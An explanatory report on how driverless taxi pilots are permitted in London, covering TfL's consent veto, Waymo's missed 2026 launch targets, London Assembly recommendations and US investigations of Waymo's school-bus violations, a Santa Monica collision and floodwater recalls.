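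TfL has a separate and much stronger power because, as London's taxi and private hire licensing authority, it can give or withhold consent. If DVSA is content for the application to proceed, it asks TfL for consent in writing. TfL then has six weeks to respond, counting the day of the request. If the request is sent on Monday 11 January 2027, TfL has until the end of Sunday 21 February.

The law treats TfL as having consented unless it refuses and gives written reasons within the six weeks. The Act does not list acceptable reasons, but in its guidance for local authorities, the government suggests that TfL might consider its transport policies, the number of cars, where they would stop and what they would do between journeys. TfL does not have to judge whether the cars drive safely, because the national agencies do that.

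Connick said the government chose this division because the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, had concluded that existing licence categories do not suit cars without drivers. For instance, if a car supplied to a customer can drive itself to the destination, a car club no longer clearly differs from private hire. The government also wanted the same safety standards and expertise across the country. In June it had no plans to change TfL's role.

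DVSA can refuse a permit even if TfL consents, but it cannot change the service TfL agreed to without going back to TfL. DVSA must also consider how far the pilot would improve understanding of what older and disabled passengers need.

On 8 March, DVSA grants Northbank a 12-month permit that names the area and the vehicles and sets conditions. TfL's six weeks were the only part of the process with a legal deadline, so a company that announces a launch date in advance, however well prepared, has to guess how long two national agencies will take.

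### How long a permit lasts

The regulations allow permits of up to five years, the same maximum as for a private hire operator's licence, but the Department for Transport expects to limit pilot permits to between 12 and 18 months. The department's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) reports that 71 of 136 consultation respondents supported the five-year maximum, and 86 of 137 supported shorter permits at first. Many of those who opposed five years wanted permits of up to one year because the technology is changing quickly.

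Northbank can apply for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires. If it applies in time, the permit remains valid until the government decides, subject to the five-year limit. The full regime should be in force by the time Northbank's permit expires in March 2028. The company would then need authorised cars and an operator's licence as well as a permit.

A company needs TfL's consent again if it wants to expand. If Northbank asks to add 20 cars, TfL gets another six weeks to decide. Waymo says it will start small in London, so it may need TfL's agreement several times.

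### If TfL refuses

If TfL sends a refusal with written reasons on 15 February, DVSA cannot grant the permit, however safe it thinks the cars are, and Northbank's application ends.

The legislation gives Northbank no specific right of appeal against TfL. The company can use any internal complaints process TfL has, or ask a court for judicial review. The court would normally examine whether TfL acted lawfully, not whether Camden needs robotaxis. Under the permit regulations, an applicant who is refused a permit has 28 days to ask the government for an internal review. This can help if DVSA refused for its own reasons, but it cannot replace TfL's consent.

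Northbank's practical option is to change the plan and apply again, perhaps with fewer cars or a different area. The regulations set no waiting period. Meanwhile, it can keep testing with safety drivers, or pay licensed drivers and sell rides as a private hire service.

### Reporting, suspension and withdrawal

Every permit must require its holder to publish reports on the service, including what the company does to meet the needs of older and disabled passengers and how it safeguards passengers generally. Safeguarding includes protecting people from harassment or abuse, which is a different problem when there is no driver who could intervene or commit the abuse. DfT suggests measures such as cameras, panic buttons and contact with remote staff.

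The Act leaves much of the content of these reports to the permit conditions. It does not require every car to be wheelchair accessible, so a company could report accurately on a service that some disabled people cannot use. DfT expects companies to record and investigate problems that disabled passengers raise. If a company shares information with the government but fails to publish it as its permit requires, the government can publish it instead.

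A permit holder must notify DVSA of serious incidents, namely collisions, injuries, vehicle fires and safeguarding incidents, within 24 hours of learning about them. It must report less serious events, including parking offences, "without unreasonable delay". The government can release factual information about safety incidents when it thinks this is in the public interest. Londoners could therefore get more information than San Francisco officials received after the power cut.

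Under the permit regulations, the government can change, suspend or withdraw a permit without the holder's agreement. It can do so if the company breaks a condition or made an important false statement in its application, even by mistake. It can also act when several cars commit the same traffic offence, a ground that suits self-driving fleets because one software error can appear in every car. Other grounds include serious disruption to traffic and unacceptable delays to emergency workers, both of which San Francisco reported in December 2025.

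DVSA normally has to explain what it intends to do and consider replies from the company and TfL before it acts. In an urgent case it can suspend the permit immediately and hear from them afterwards. TfL can argue for or against a suspension, but once it has consented to a service, only the national government can take the cars off the road under the permit scheme.

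## What became of the April pilot and the September target?

Waymo's cars began driving themselves in London in April, with safety drivers in the front and no passengers. The company had hoped to launch to the public in September but did not. Wright (2026) reported on 15 October, in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, that none of the companies hoping to run driverless taxis in the capital had formally applied for a permit.

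The government also missed its date. In June 2025 it promised pilots without safety drivers in spring 2026, according to the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (2026). TfL was supposed to issue guidance on what it would expect from applicants before giving its consent. TfL sources said in the summer that the guidance would come "shortly", according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*.

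| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Government, June 2025: pilots without safety drivers in spring 2026 | Applications opened on 15 May, but nobody had applied by mid-October |
| Waymo, January 2026: a pilot in April | Tests with safety drivers began, without passengers |
| Waymo, January 2026: open to the public as soon as September | No permit and no service |
| Waymo, April 2026: driverless rides "this year" | No commercial rides by the end of November, and no launch date |
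| TfL sources, July 2026: guidance "shortly" | TfL was still drafting it in mid-October |

### From February to early December

Lord Hendy, a transport minister, said on 19 February that the government intended to introduce the permit scheme in the spring, according to Parallel Parliament's *Taxis* (2026). On 23 April Simon Lightwood, the roads minister, wrote to MPs that the government had laid the regulations before Parliament, as Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads, Department for Transport* (2026) summarises. Applications opened on 15 May, so the scheme started in spring as planned, but ministers had not kept their earlier promise of pilots.

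Waymo began testing without waiting for the scheme, because tests with a safety driver don't need a permit. On 14 April, Waymo (2026) announced that its cars had started driving themselves with trained specialists behind the wheel. According to the London Assembly's *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (2026), the fleet had grown from about 24 cars in January to about 100 and was carrying no passengers. Waymo had planned a test area of about 100 square miles.

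The April pilot started on time, but it was a test of the technology, not a taxi service. The April announcement repeated that driverless rides would come "this year" but did not mention the September target. Waymo was still spending as if a launch was close. It said it was setting up several service centres across London and hiring people to run them.

The tests continued over the summer while the transport committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor of London, held an investigation. It questioned TfL, the operators and officials from other cities. On 5 August the committee's chair, Caroline Russell, responded to TfL's approval of a trial of up to 15 Uber and Wayve cars with licensed drivers at the wheel. She said the committee would not expect TfL to consent to fully autonomous operation yet, because it still had many questions about protecting passengers.

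Uber and Wayve started selling those rides on 3 September under private hire law. The next day, Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process in London. The Irish Times reported that Waymo was still testing without passengers. By mid-September, Waymo was opening driverless services in one American city after another, but Popa found that London's September date had arrived with no permit in place.

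In January, Waymo had given specific months for its plans. By September its tone had changed. Wright reported that in a document published that month, "Vision for London", the company said it was ready to work with the city "to earn its consent".

Sources differ on whether any company had applied for the pilot. On 24 July techUK (2026), a trade body whose members include self-driving companies, said that pilot applications were "now under consideration" and awaiting TfL's approval. In October, Wright found no formal applications from Waymo, from Wayve and Uber, or from Freenow, the Lyft-owned taxi app working with the Chinese company Baidu. techUK may have been counting TfL's summer talks with several potential operators as applications. Wright's account is later and more specific, and it fits Popa's finding that nobody had finished the first stage.

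By early December Wright's report was seven weeks old, so Waymo could have applied since, but that would have left very little time for a launch in 2026. TfL has six weeks to reply once DVSA asks for its consent, so unless DVSA asked by 20 November, TfL has until the new year. TfL can reply sooner, but the national agencies would also have had to assess the cars and the company within a few weeks of receiving the application.

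It is also unclear whether anyone outside Waymo has ridden in one of its London cars. In the United States, the company carries employees and their guests before it opens a service to the public, and it may have done something similar in London since September. Waymo's London page still listed no launch date at the end of November.

### Why nobody had applied

Even without a dispute, September would have been difficult. A company that applied on the day the scheme opened would have had less than 16 weeks until 1 September, and TfL could take up to six of them. That left under ten weeks for two national agencies to audit the safety case, test the cars and inspect the taxi operation, under a scheme no one had used before. Waymo chose its target in January, before the government had laid the regulations.

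This explains why the September target was optimistic, but not why five months passed without an application. There are several explanations, some much better supported than others.

Anonymous sources blamed TfL, telling the Financial Times that it had refused to produce the guidelines companies needed to launch, as Kersley recounts. The lack of guidance is well documented. In July Wright, in *How will ‘robotaxis’ work in London?*, expected it shortly, as did TfL's own sources. In October the London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) said TfL had promised guidance without giving a timeframe. But the claim that TfL was refusing to write it, rather than just being slow, rests on the word of the anonymous sources.

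Waymo did not legally have to wait for the guidance, since six weeks of silence from TfL counts as consent. But it had good reason to wait until it knew how many cars TfL would accept and where, because it might otherwise design a service for central London and then learn that TfL wanted it to start in the suburbs.

TfL gave a different explanation in public. Its commissioner, Andy Lord, told the Assembly's transport committee in March that automated cars would have to meet the existing private hire rules, and that "no driverless vehicle would comply as it stands" (OnLondon, *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*). He also said that TfL could refuse a licence to any service that did not meet the rules. By the end of April, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) was describing tensions between TfL and a government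 that wanted services running that year.

Lord's statement does not identify a legal obstacle to a driverless permit, because taxi and private hire law does not apply to a service with such a permit. OnLondon noted this at the time, and also that the government had not yet published the detailed rules. Lord may have been describing the law as it stood in March, or the standard he thought TfL should keep. His evidence still shows that TfL was reluctant, and Waymo had reason to take that seriously, given TfL's veto.

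Kersley spent two weeks interviewing current and former TfL insiders, operators and researchers. He attributes the delay to infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology, and a power struggle involving the Green Party at City Hall, and concluded that blaming TfL's guidance alone was too simple. Insiders are often the only people who can describe infighting, but they may have taken part in it, so those claims need more caution than the claims about missing guidance.

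Some public evidence suggests that the technology was a problem. The committee heard that hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres were causing risk, although in the summary in the October report Russell did not say which company's cars were involved. Waymo withdrew its driverless cars from American motorways in November, too late to explain the missed September date, but the withdrawal could affect an application now.

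National politics may have mattered too. Keir Starmer's government was enthusiastic about robotaxis. Wright, citing the Financial Times, wrote that Andy Burnham's government seems to have been uneasy about the pace. That unease would make it harder to blame City Hall for everything, but the evidence for it is thin compared with TfL's public statements.

The most important unknown is whether Waymo had a complete safety case ready in the summer. If it did, and was waiting only to learn what TfL wanted, the anonymous sources were largely right. If its engineers were still collecting evidence from London's streets, earlier guidance would have made little difference to the launch date. The second possibility is at least as likely, because Waymo's cars had been driving themselves in the city for only a month when applications opened.

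### The argument over who should decide

The delay stems from a disagreement about regulatory power. TfL licenses London's black cabs and minicabs, but it is only a "consenting authority" for driverless taxis (London Assembly, *Robocabs in London*, 2026).

Lord told the committee in March that the government risked "cutting across" London's devolved powers. He was also unhappy about being left out of the testing, and said that no trial then under way involved TfL or any commercial service. Russell, a Green member of the Assembly, complained in the summer that the government had been allowing trials without giving TfL any say. She wanted TfL to help decide what data the companies must share and how the vehicles should work.

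TfL's veto also does not cover every use of driverless vehicles. Lord confirmed that companies could seek approval for other uses, such as delivering shopping or food, without TfL's agreement. This would not help Waymo sell rides, but it would matter to a transport authority trying to manage the total number of driverless vehicles on its roads.

DfT replies that London already has a say. A spokesperson said that no permit for the capital can go ahead without TfL's consent, and that Parliament fully scrutinised this arrangement before it became law. In its June letter to the committee, the department said local traffic authorities, including TfL and the boroughs, would "consider local impacts and suitability". It defended a national permit, arguing that old licence categories do not fit driverless cars and that safety standards should be the same everywhere. Connick also acknowledged in the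 letter that London was likely to have a leading role in early services and that working well with TfL was important.

The case for national safety checks is strong. It would be wasteful for Manchester, Leeds and London each to employ engineers to examine the same software, and a car that cannot recognise a pedestrian in one city is unlikely to be safe in another. But TfL knows more than DVSA about how many taxis should operate in Camden and where they should wait.

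Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, told the committee in July that TfL cannot attach conditions to a permit it does not issue, and that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". For example, TfL might consent to 40 cars on the understanding that they will avoid a busy bus route at rush hour. If the cars then used the route at that time, TfL could complain, but it would have to rely on DVSA to act.

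Calderato's description slightly understates TfL's influence. Waymo would need new consent each time it wanted to expand, and a company that had broken its earlier promises could expect a refusal. TfL's main weakness is that it cannot shrink or stop a service it has already agreed to.

### What the Assembly's committee recommended

The London Assembly's *DfT v TfL* (2026) announced the transport committee's report on 12 October. The committee had not heard enough evidence to be convinced that London should welcome driverless passenger services. It doubted, among other things, whether American safety results would apply to London's roads.

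Its main recommendation on powers was that the government should let TfL issue and withdraw APS permits and cap fleet sizes once the full AV Act rules take effect in 2027. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the committee saw the current permit system as an interim arrangement for small trials. The timing makes sense, since the government will be writing the permanent rules anyway.

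The proposal is compatible with much of DfT's argument, because TfL could take over the permits while national engineers continued to judge the cars. The government could still object that a taxi from London to an airport in West Sussex or Essex might then need permission from several authorities, each with its own conditions. That is a reasonable objection to purely local permits, but a weaker one to letting London limit how many cars work within its boundary.

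For the period before any change in the law, the committee wanted TfL to be demanding about consent. According to Wright, it recommended:

- **Safety and emergencies.** TfL should set strict safety standards and require better arrangements between operators, the police and the other emergency services.
- **Data.** Companies should share comprehensive data with the authorities.
- **Empty miles.** Companies should have to monitor how far their cars travel without passengers.

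The last of these would give TfL information it needs to judge requests for more cars, because a fleet that spends half its time empty adds much more traffic per passenger than one that is usually occupied. But the companies would be supplying the figures, so TfL would need a way to check them.

The committee also commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners, carried out between 12 and 19 June. It found that 42% opposed driverless passenger vehicles and 29% favoured them, with safety and technical failure the main worries. In answer to a separate question, 29% said they would be likely to use them. London had no such service at the time, so most respondents were judging something they had never tried. The survey is therefore better evidence of the political risk for the Mayor than of how many people would eventually book a ride.

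The recommendations are not binding. The Assembly can question the Mayor and embarrass him, but only the government can hand over the permits. However, TfL can use the advice on consent immediately, and Wright expected it to inform the guidance TfL was drafting.

### The Mayor's test and his request for a cap

Sadiq Khan, the Mayor, said in an answer published on 4 December 2025, well before Waymo's museum event, that there was no real evidence yet of how automated services would affect taxis or other transport in London, but they could take trips away from both taxis and minicabs. Highways News' *London’s mayor says he’ll minimise driverless effect on taxi trade* describes his promise to work with the industry and unions to protect jobs. He also said TfL's consent would depend on whether an application supported his transport strategy.

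That could be a demanding test. The strategy aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from collisions on London's streets by 2041. It also aims for 80% of trips to be on foot, by cycle or by public transport by then, and for traffic to fall by 10% to 15%. Safer cars could help reduce deaths and injuries, but a Waymo ride does not count towards the 80% target, and it adds to traffic unless it replaces another car journey.

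Waymo replies that its cars would complement public transport by taking people to the Tube or the bus. Some journeys would do this, especially in outer London. A robotaxi trip to the station helps Khan's targets if the passenger would otherwise have driven there, but hurts them if the passenger would have taken a bus. To apply the strategy strictly, TfL would therefore need to know what Waymo's passengers would have done without the service, which no one can measure in London before it opens. A small pilot could provide some of this evidence, which is a good reason to allow one even if TfL is sceptical.

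Khan's deputy for transport, Seb Dance, told the committee in March that the opportunities from automated vehicles were "unproven" and that a lot of work was needed to establish whether they would bring a net safety benefit. By November the Mayor was lobbying for TfL to have more control over automated vehicles and had raised the possibility of a cap on their numbers, according to a Guardian report cited by EconoTimes. His concerns were congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods. The report gave no figure for the cap and no timetable.

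A cap would give TfL more control over robotaxis than it has over minicabs. Lord told the committee that London had some 130,000 registered minicabs and that the number was heading towards "unsustainable" levels. The government had not capped it, Lord said, or stopped drivers and vehicles licensed elsewhere from working in the capital, even though they might not meet London's standards. Waymo's 100 cars equal less than 0.1% of the minicab total, so limiting them would do almost nothing to reduce today's traffic.

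The stronger reason for a cap is that the number of driverless taxis could grow later. Waymo already had about 1,000 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area in January, and three groups of companies want to operate in London. TfL can refuse each company's request to expand under the pilot scheme, but this is a clumsy way to limit the total, because the first companies to apply could use up the space. It also gives TfL no way to reduce the number of cars if traffic gets worse.

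On 3 December the Assembly called on Khan and TfL to research how automated vehicles could fit into a model led by public transport, according to the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026). The call follows from the committee's argument in October that London should start with its transport problems and ask how the technology could help, instead of accepting the taxi service that operators propose. The research could influence what TfL wants from driverless vehicles in the long run, but the call for it does not change the permit rules or stop Waymo from applying.

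## What was Waymo under investigation for in the US in January 2026?

In the week of the museum event, US safety agencies were investigating Waymo because its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children, and one had hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened its investigation of the collision on 28 January, the day of the event. The NTSB, the accident investigator, had announced its own school-bus investigation on 23 January, the day of the collision, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

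The cars in both cases used Waymo's fifth-generation system, as the London cars do.

### How US regulators oversee robotaxis

British officials will examine a driverless car before it carries passengers. No federal agency does this in the United States. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal standards include no test of how well software drives. Each state decides whether driverless cars can use its roads. California requires permits from two state agencies, while Texas and Georgia set much lighter conditions in 2025.

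NHTSA gets involved once the cars are running. Companies must report certain crashes to it. Its defects office can open a preliminary evaluation, demand documents and video, and push for a recall if it finds a safety defect. If it doubts that a recall solved the problem, it can open a second investigation, called a recall query. A software recall is mostly paperwork because the company updates the cars remotely.

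A company that ignores NHTSA's questions can be fined. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, NHTSA cited penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

The NTSB establishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall or fine a company over a defect. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety specialist Phil Koopman expected the agency's final report on the incidents to take 12 to 24 months.

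The reporting rules mainly cover crashes, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone may not trigger a report. NHTSA learned of the first school-bus case from the media.

### The school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. On most roads, drivers in both directions must stop until the bus driver turns the signals off, because children may be crossing. Britain has no equivalent law, so Waymo's London taxis will not face this exact problem, but the case is still useful for judging how Waymo finds and fixes a dangerous fault.

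On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta, Georgia, came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 cars. NHTSA wrote in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and that similar incidents were highly likely to have happened already.

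The Austin school district in Texas, whose buses carry cameras, eventually counted 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing its school buses between the first day of term on 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported a district official's complaint that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign.

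Waymo explained the cause in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Driving on was illegal, and Waymo's testing had not caught the problem.

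Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a fix before the next regular release, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

Austin ISD's lawyer wrote in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, that Waymo had given an assurance on 5 November that updates were in place, and that five violations had followed. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5.20 to 9.30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

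Those five violations are weaker evidence against the update than the district believed. If FOX 7's dates are right, all five happened by 14 November, while Waymo was still installing the software, so the cars involved may not have had it yet. The violations still show that Waymo's assurance was premature.

An incident on 1 December was harder to excuse, because every car had the update by then. A Waymo drove past a bus as students were boarding, after the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

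The district told Reuters that Waymo had refused to stop operating at school-run times (*NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times*, Claims Journal, 2025). Texas law prevents local authorities from regulating self-driving cars, so the district could send Waymo tickets but could not order the cars off the road.

NHTSA had more influence. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of its defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would suspend operations as requested, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. The company announced the recall of 3,067 cars on 5 December and filed it on 10 December.

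The remedy was the update that Waymo had finished installing on 17 November, so the recall did not change how the cars drove and included no new fix for the incident on 1 December. Waymo said it believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

In the recall filing, Waymo reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault. It did not explain why that figure was lower than Austin's 19, but some of the district's cases may have had another cause.

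### What happened after the recall

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo Jaguar stopped for a school bus picking up students on a four-lane Austin street. Its software then sent the company's remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

These details come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), published on 3 March. In the autumn failures described in the recall filing, the software wrongly determined that the car should get out of the bus's way. In January, the car was correctly waiting until a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. This incident could still have happened even if Waymo had completely fixed the original fault, because the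 update did not prevent mistakes by remote workers.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus during the stop had human drivers. School Bus Fleet reported that the Austin district has recorded thousands of such violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers.

This gives some support to Waymo's comparison with humans, but a fair comparison requires violation rates. Waymo had at most a few hundred cars in a city with hundreds of thousands of vehicles, so it would account for a small share of violations even if its cars were much worse than average. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a rate, but the answer is not public.

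Austin reported another incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a route for students with special needs, and the NTSB later began looking at one from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

NHTSA's most important finding so far, made in November 2026, was that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA replaced its October 2025 investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the remedy was adequate and why the later incidents occurred.

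The number of violations per school bus encounter may have fallen sharply after the update, even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while NHTSA could have drawn on many more months after it, when Waymo also had more cars. Outsiders cannot check whether the rate fell because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that summarises the filing.

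The November update did not end the violations, as the Austin district had warned in December. Waymo replied to the new query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is correct, later changes may have worked. However, schools were closed for part of that time, and Waymo is cited only if someone records the violation.

### The child in Santa Monica

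The collision happened at about 8.30 am on Friday 23 January. A Waymo Jaguar, empty after dropping off a passenger outside the school, turned left onto 24th Street and drove past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue, went round its front and ran across the road towards the school.

The car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit the student near its front right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A remote worker in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police came. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is also preliminary and does not give a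 cause.

Waymo and NHTSA had both said that the girl came from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which examined video from the school and the car, describes the SUV as part of the queue. That makes the danger easier to foresee, because a driver passing a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time has good reason to expect a child to appear from between them.

Waymo said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026). In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), the company said a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

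Waymo's 14 mph figure came from what it called a peer-reviewed model. The description fits NIEON, a model Waymo published in 2022, which represents a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. The model estimates when that driver would recognise a developing danger and start to brake. A simulation then replays the event with the modelled driver's response in place of the car's.

This comparison is demanding in one respect, because real drivers are often distracted. But it tests how quickly the driver reacts after the child appears. If the imaginary driver is in "this same situation", they are presumably also passing the queue at 17 mph, so the model leaves out the possibility that a careful person would already have slowed down.

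By a rough calculation, if the Waymo had been doing 15 mph instead of 17 and had braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped just short of the girl. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more road (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). By the same arithmetic, a human driver passing the queue at 10 mph would also have had room to stop, even with the slower reactions in Waymo's model. The speeds are rounded and the margin at 15 mph is small, but Waymo's claim to have outperformed a careful human depends on how fast that human would have been driving.

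The collision took place in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argued that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but the car had just turned a corner and may still have been accelerating, so it could have left the slower zone within the limit. The NTSB has published only one speed, and a full record of the car's last few seconds before the collision would show whether it had broken the 15 mph limit.

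William Riggs, who studies self-driving cars at the University of San Francisco, defended the car's driving. He told KQED that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been far more severe at a higher speed. He is right, but he is comparing the car with typical drivers. NHTSA is applying a stricter standard in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which examines whether the car showed "appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby.

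British officials would have to ask much the same question, because driving at 17 mph would be legal on a London street with a 20 mph limit but might not meet the competent and careful standard. In November 2026, Reuters mentioned NHTSA's investigation of the collision but reported no outcome.

### The earlier recalls

The school-bus recall was Waymo's fourth in under two years. Each time, the company changed its software after its cars had made the mistake on public roads.

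| Recall filed | Fault | Cars affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Software misjudged the path of a vehicle under tow, and two cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix | 444 | Software update |
| June 2024 | A car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley | 672 | Software and map updates |
| May 2025 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software update, finished in December 2024 |
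| December 2025 | Cars drove on before stopped school buses had turned off their signals | 3,067 | Software update, finished in November 2025 |

The growing numbers mainly reflect a growing fleet and are not a measure of how serious each fault was.

The recall for gates and chains took much longer than the one for school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and the agency and Waymo eventually identified 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo finished updating the fleet on 26 December 2024 and filed the recall the following May to meet its reporting obligations. There was therefore no formal public notice of the defect until more than four months after the repair.

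Waymo has issued more recalls since, including two in November 2026 that each covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### What readers in London were told

British readers could have learned about the school bus case before the museum event from The Independent's *Waymo now under federal investigation*. But when The Independent reported the London timetable, it referred to the case only in the caption of a video showing a Waymo passing an Austin school bus. The article's text mentioned neither investigation. It said Waymo had grown in America despite "stringent regulations", which overstates the rules, since there is no federal test before the cars go into service. It also quoted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, saying that the company was making roads safer.

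Reporters had a better reason to leave out the Santa Monica investigation, because NHTSA did not disclose it until Thursday 29 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026). Waymo had presented its plans in London the day before, but it published its own statement about the collision that same day.

Waymo responded to both cases by comparing its cars with human drivers. When he announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. In January the company cited a simulation in which a human driver hit the girl at 14 mph. Even if both figures are right, they do not address the Austin district's complaint that Waymo kept its cars on the road during the school run while they were still passing stopped buses.

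## What have US regulators found since the announcement?

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, found that Waymo's driverless cars were an "imminent hazard" on the state's motorways and banned them from those roads. The cars had kept entering lanes closed for roadworks, even after a software recall in June meant to stop this. Waymo had issued another recall in May because its cars could drive into floodwater. On 9 November, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a new investigation into Waymo over school-bus safety violations, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

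The DMV reached its own finding, but the evidence on the two recalls is less independent because companies write the recall reports that NHTSA publishes. Most of what outsiders know about the causes of these faults therefore comes from Waymo.

### Driving into floodwater

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept the car away but injured nobody, according to The Washington Times (2026).

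The car had detected the water, so the fault was in how the software responded, as with the original school-bus fault. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. It left the field for the cause blank. One likely difficulty is that cameras and lidar detect the water's surface but not its depth. A taxi can't stop for every puddle, and deep water in a dip can look much like a shallow puddle.

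Waymo responded on the day of the flood by narrowing its service area. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. These limits did not make a car stop if it still reached floodwater. They applied to all 3,791 affected cars, which used the company's fifth- or sixth-generation system.

Waymo's safety board decided on 24 April to issue a recall. The company was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May. In its letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing the remedy.

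The interim limits failed within a month. On 20 May, more than two inches (five centimetres) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street in the Midtown district. Waymo told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that the street had flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash-flood advisory, and that such alerts were only one of the inputs it used to monitor the weather. The limits offer little protection when a flood is unexpected, because they work by keeping cars away from places where flooding is expected.

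The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* blamed a software patch that Waymo had sent to the fleet less than two weeks earlier. This does not match the recall report, which describes the interim remedy as operating limits and map changes introduced on 20 April. The Atlanta incident showed that the limits were inadequate, but it did not test the permanent fix, which Waymo had not finished.

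One Atlanta passenger told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull into a flooded church car park for safety. Pulling over is the car's usual safety procedure.

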